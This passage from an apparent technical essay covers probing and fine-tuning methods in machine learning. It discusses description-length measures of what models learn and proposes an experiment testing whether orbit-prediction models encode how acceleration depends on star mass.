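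In the ELMo experiments, the code for parts of speech was 53% longer on the random first layer than on the trained one (294 kilobits against 192). Accuracy was only slightly lower on the random layer, at 95.7% against 97.8%, but the error rate was nearly double. Code length is more useful when accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe predicted random tags more accurately than real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was 75% longer.

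The total still depends on the number of labels, and it grows without limit if the labels are partly unpredictable. Whitney and colleagues therefore have the researcher choose a tolerance, which is a loss low enough to count as solving the task. They then measure either how many labels the probe needs to reach the tolerance or how many bits the code uses above it, a quantity they call the surplus description length. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits per label, A needs 10 labels, B needs 100, and C never reaches it.

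Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply a similar measure to fine-tuning. They want to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Their measure is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − nL_test,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of label i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of labels, and L_test is the final model's average cost on new examples. If A and B both end at 0.2 bits per label, their excess is 26 and 71 bits. A's smaller excess means that it had less to learn from the labels to reach the same performance.

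But C's excess is zero, since its loss starts and ends at 1 bit per label. A small excess can therefore mean that the model already had the ability or that it learned nothing, and readers need the final loss to tell which. Donoway and colleagues also point out that their measure concerns a model's predictions, not what its representations contain. The measure requires test examples from the same distribution as the labels, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning on one star mass and testing on others. For the orbit dispute, publishing the learning curves themselves, separately for familiar and unfamiliar systems, would be more informative.

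### The missing orbit experiment

Internò and colleagues fitted their linear probe with varied labels and fine-tuned with narrow ones. The two missing combinations are a linear probe with narrow labels and fine-tuning with varied ones. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on varied systems but did not fit a linear probe to the same labels.

A full experiment would test all eight combinations of three choices: narrow or varied labels, frozen or fine-tuned weights, and a pretrained or an untrained model. Each set of labels could cover 1,000 single-planet systems, with ten labels per system. Every star in the narrow set would have the Sun's mass, while those in the varied set would range from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The two sets should otherwise be the same, including the sizes of the orbits. Repeating the experiment with 10 and 100 systems would give the learning curves.

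The probe and the fine-tuned network should use the same layer. If the probe performs best on the validation systems at the tenth block, the fine-tuned network should also end there, with a linear head in place of the last two blocks.

The score should be R² rather than correlation. Suppose a method learns from Sun-like stars that acceleration falls with the square of distance but ignores the star's mass. On test stars of 7 to 10 solar masses, its predictions would be 7 to 10 times too small. That is a nearly constant offset on the logarithmic scale, so the correlation would still be close to 1, but R² would be below zero.

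The next table gives the most likely explanation for some possible results of the pretrained model, assuming the untrained model scores low throughout.

| Frozen, narrow labels | Frozen, varied labels | Fine-tuned, narrow labels | Fine-tuned, varied labels | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | High | Fine-tuning does harm when the labels are narrow |
| High | High | Low | Low | Fine-tuning does harm even with varied labels |
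| Low | High | Low | High | Narrow labels are inadequate for either method |
| Low | Low | Low | High | A linear probe can't read the acceleration at this layer, but pretraining helps the model learn it |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Pretraining supplied little that either method could use |

Internò and colleagues blame the damage on fine-tuning with narrow data, so they would expect the result in the first row. The result in the third row would mean that their comparison mostly measured the difference between the two sets of labels.

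A high score for the frozen model with *narrow* labels would be the best evidence that the model had already combined distance and star mass as Newton's law does. Labels from stars of a single mass can't teach a probe how acceleration depends on mass, so if the probe still predicted accelerations correctly for heavier stars, that dependence must have come from the model's activations. A low score would be less informative, because many probes fit the narrow labels equally well, and ridge regression might choose a wrong one even if a correct one exists.

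If an untrained model matched the pretrained model after both were fine-tuned on varied labels, the labels would have been enough to teach the task. If a linear probe did equally well on both frozen models, the score would reflect the architecture and not anything the pretrained model had learned about orbits. In a related comparison, Christou and colleagues varied the pretraining of orbit models and kept the fine-tuning the same.

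Head-first fine-tuning, a gentler method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, would help to locate any damage. It starts with the trained linear probe as its head, so its initial score equals the probe's. If the score on unfamiliar stars falls during training, the updates to the model must be responsible. If it stays high while ordinary fine-tuning fails, the latter's randomly initialized head was probably the problem.

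Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. For a 768 × 768 matrix, rank 4 means training 6,144 weights instead of 589,824. Running the experiment at ranks 1, 4 and 16 would show whether the damage grows with rank. Low-rank fine-tuning can still cause damage, because it limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change but not the size of the change.

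After each fine-tuning run, the researcher should also fit a new linear probe to the fine-tuned model, with varied labels that were not used in fine-tuning. If this probe does much worse than the one on the original model, an MLP probe could help determine whether fine-tuning removed the information or only made it harder to read.
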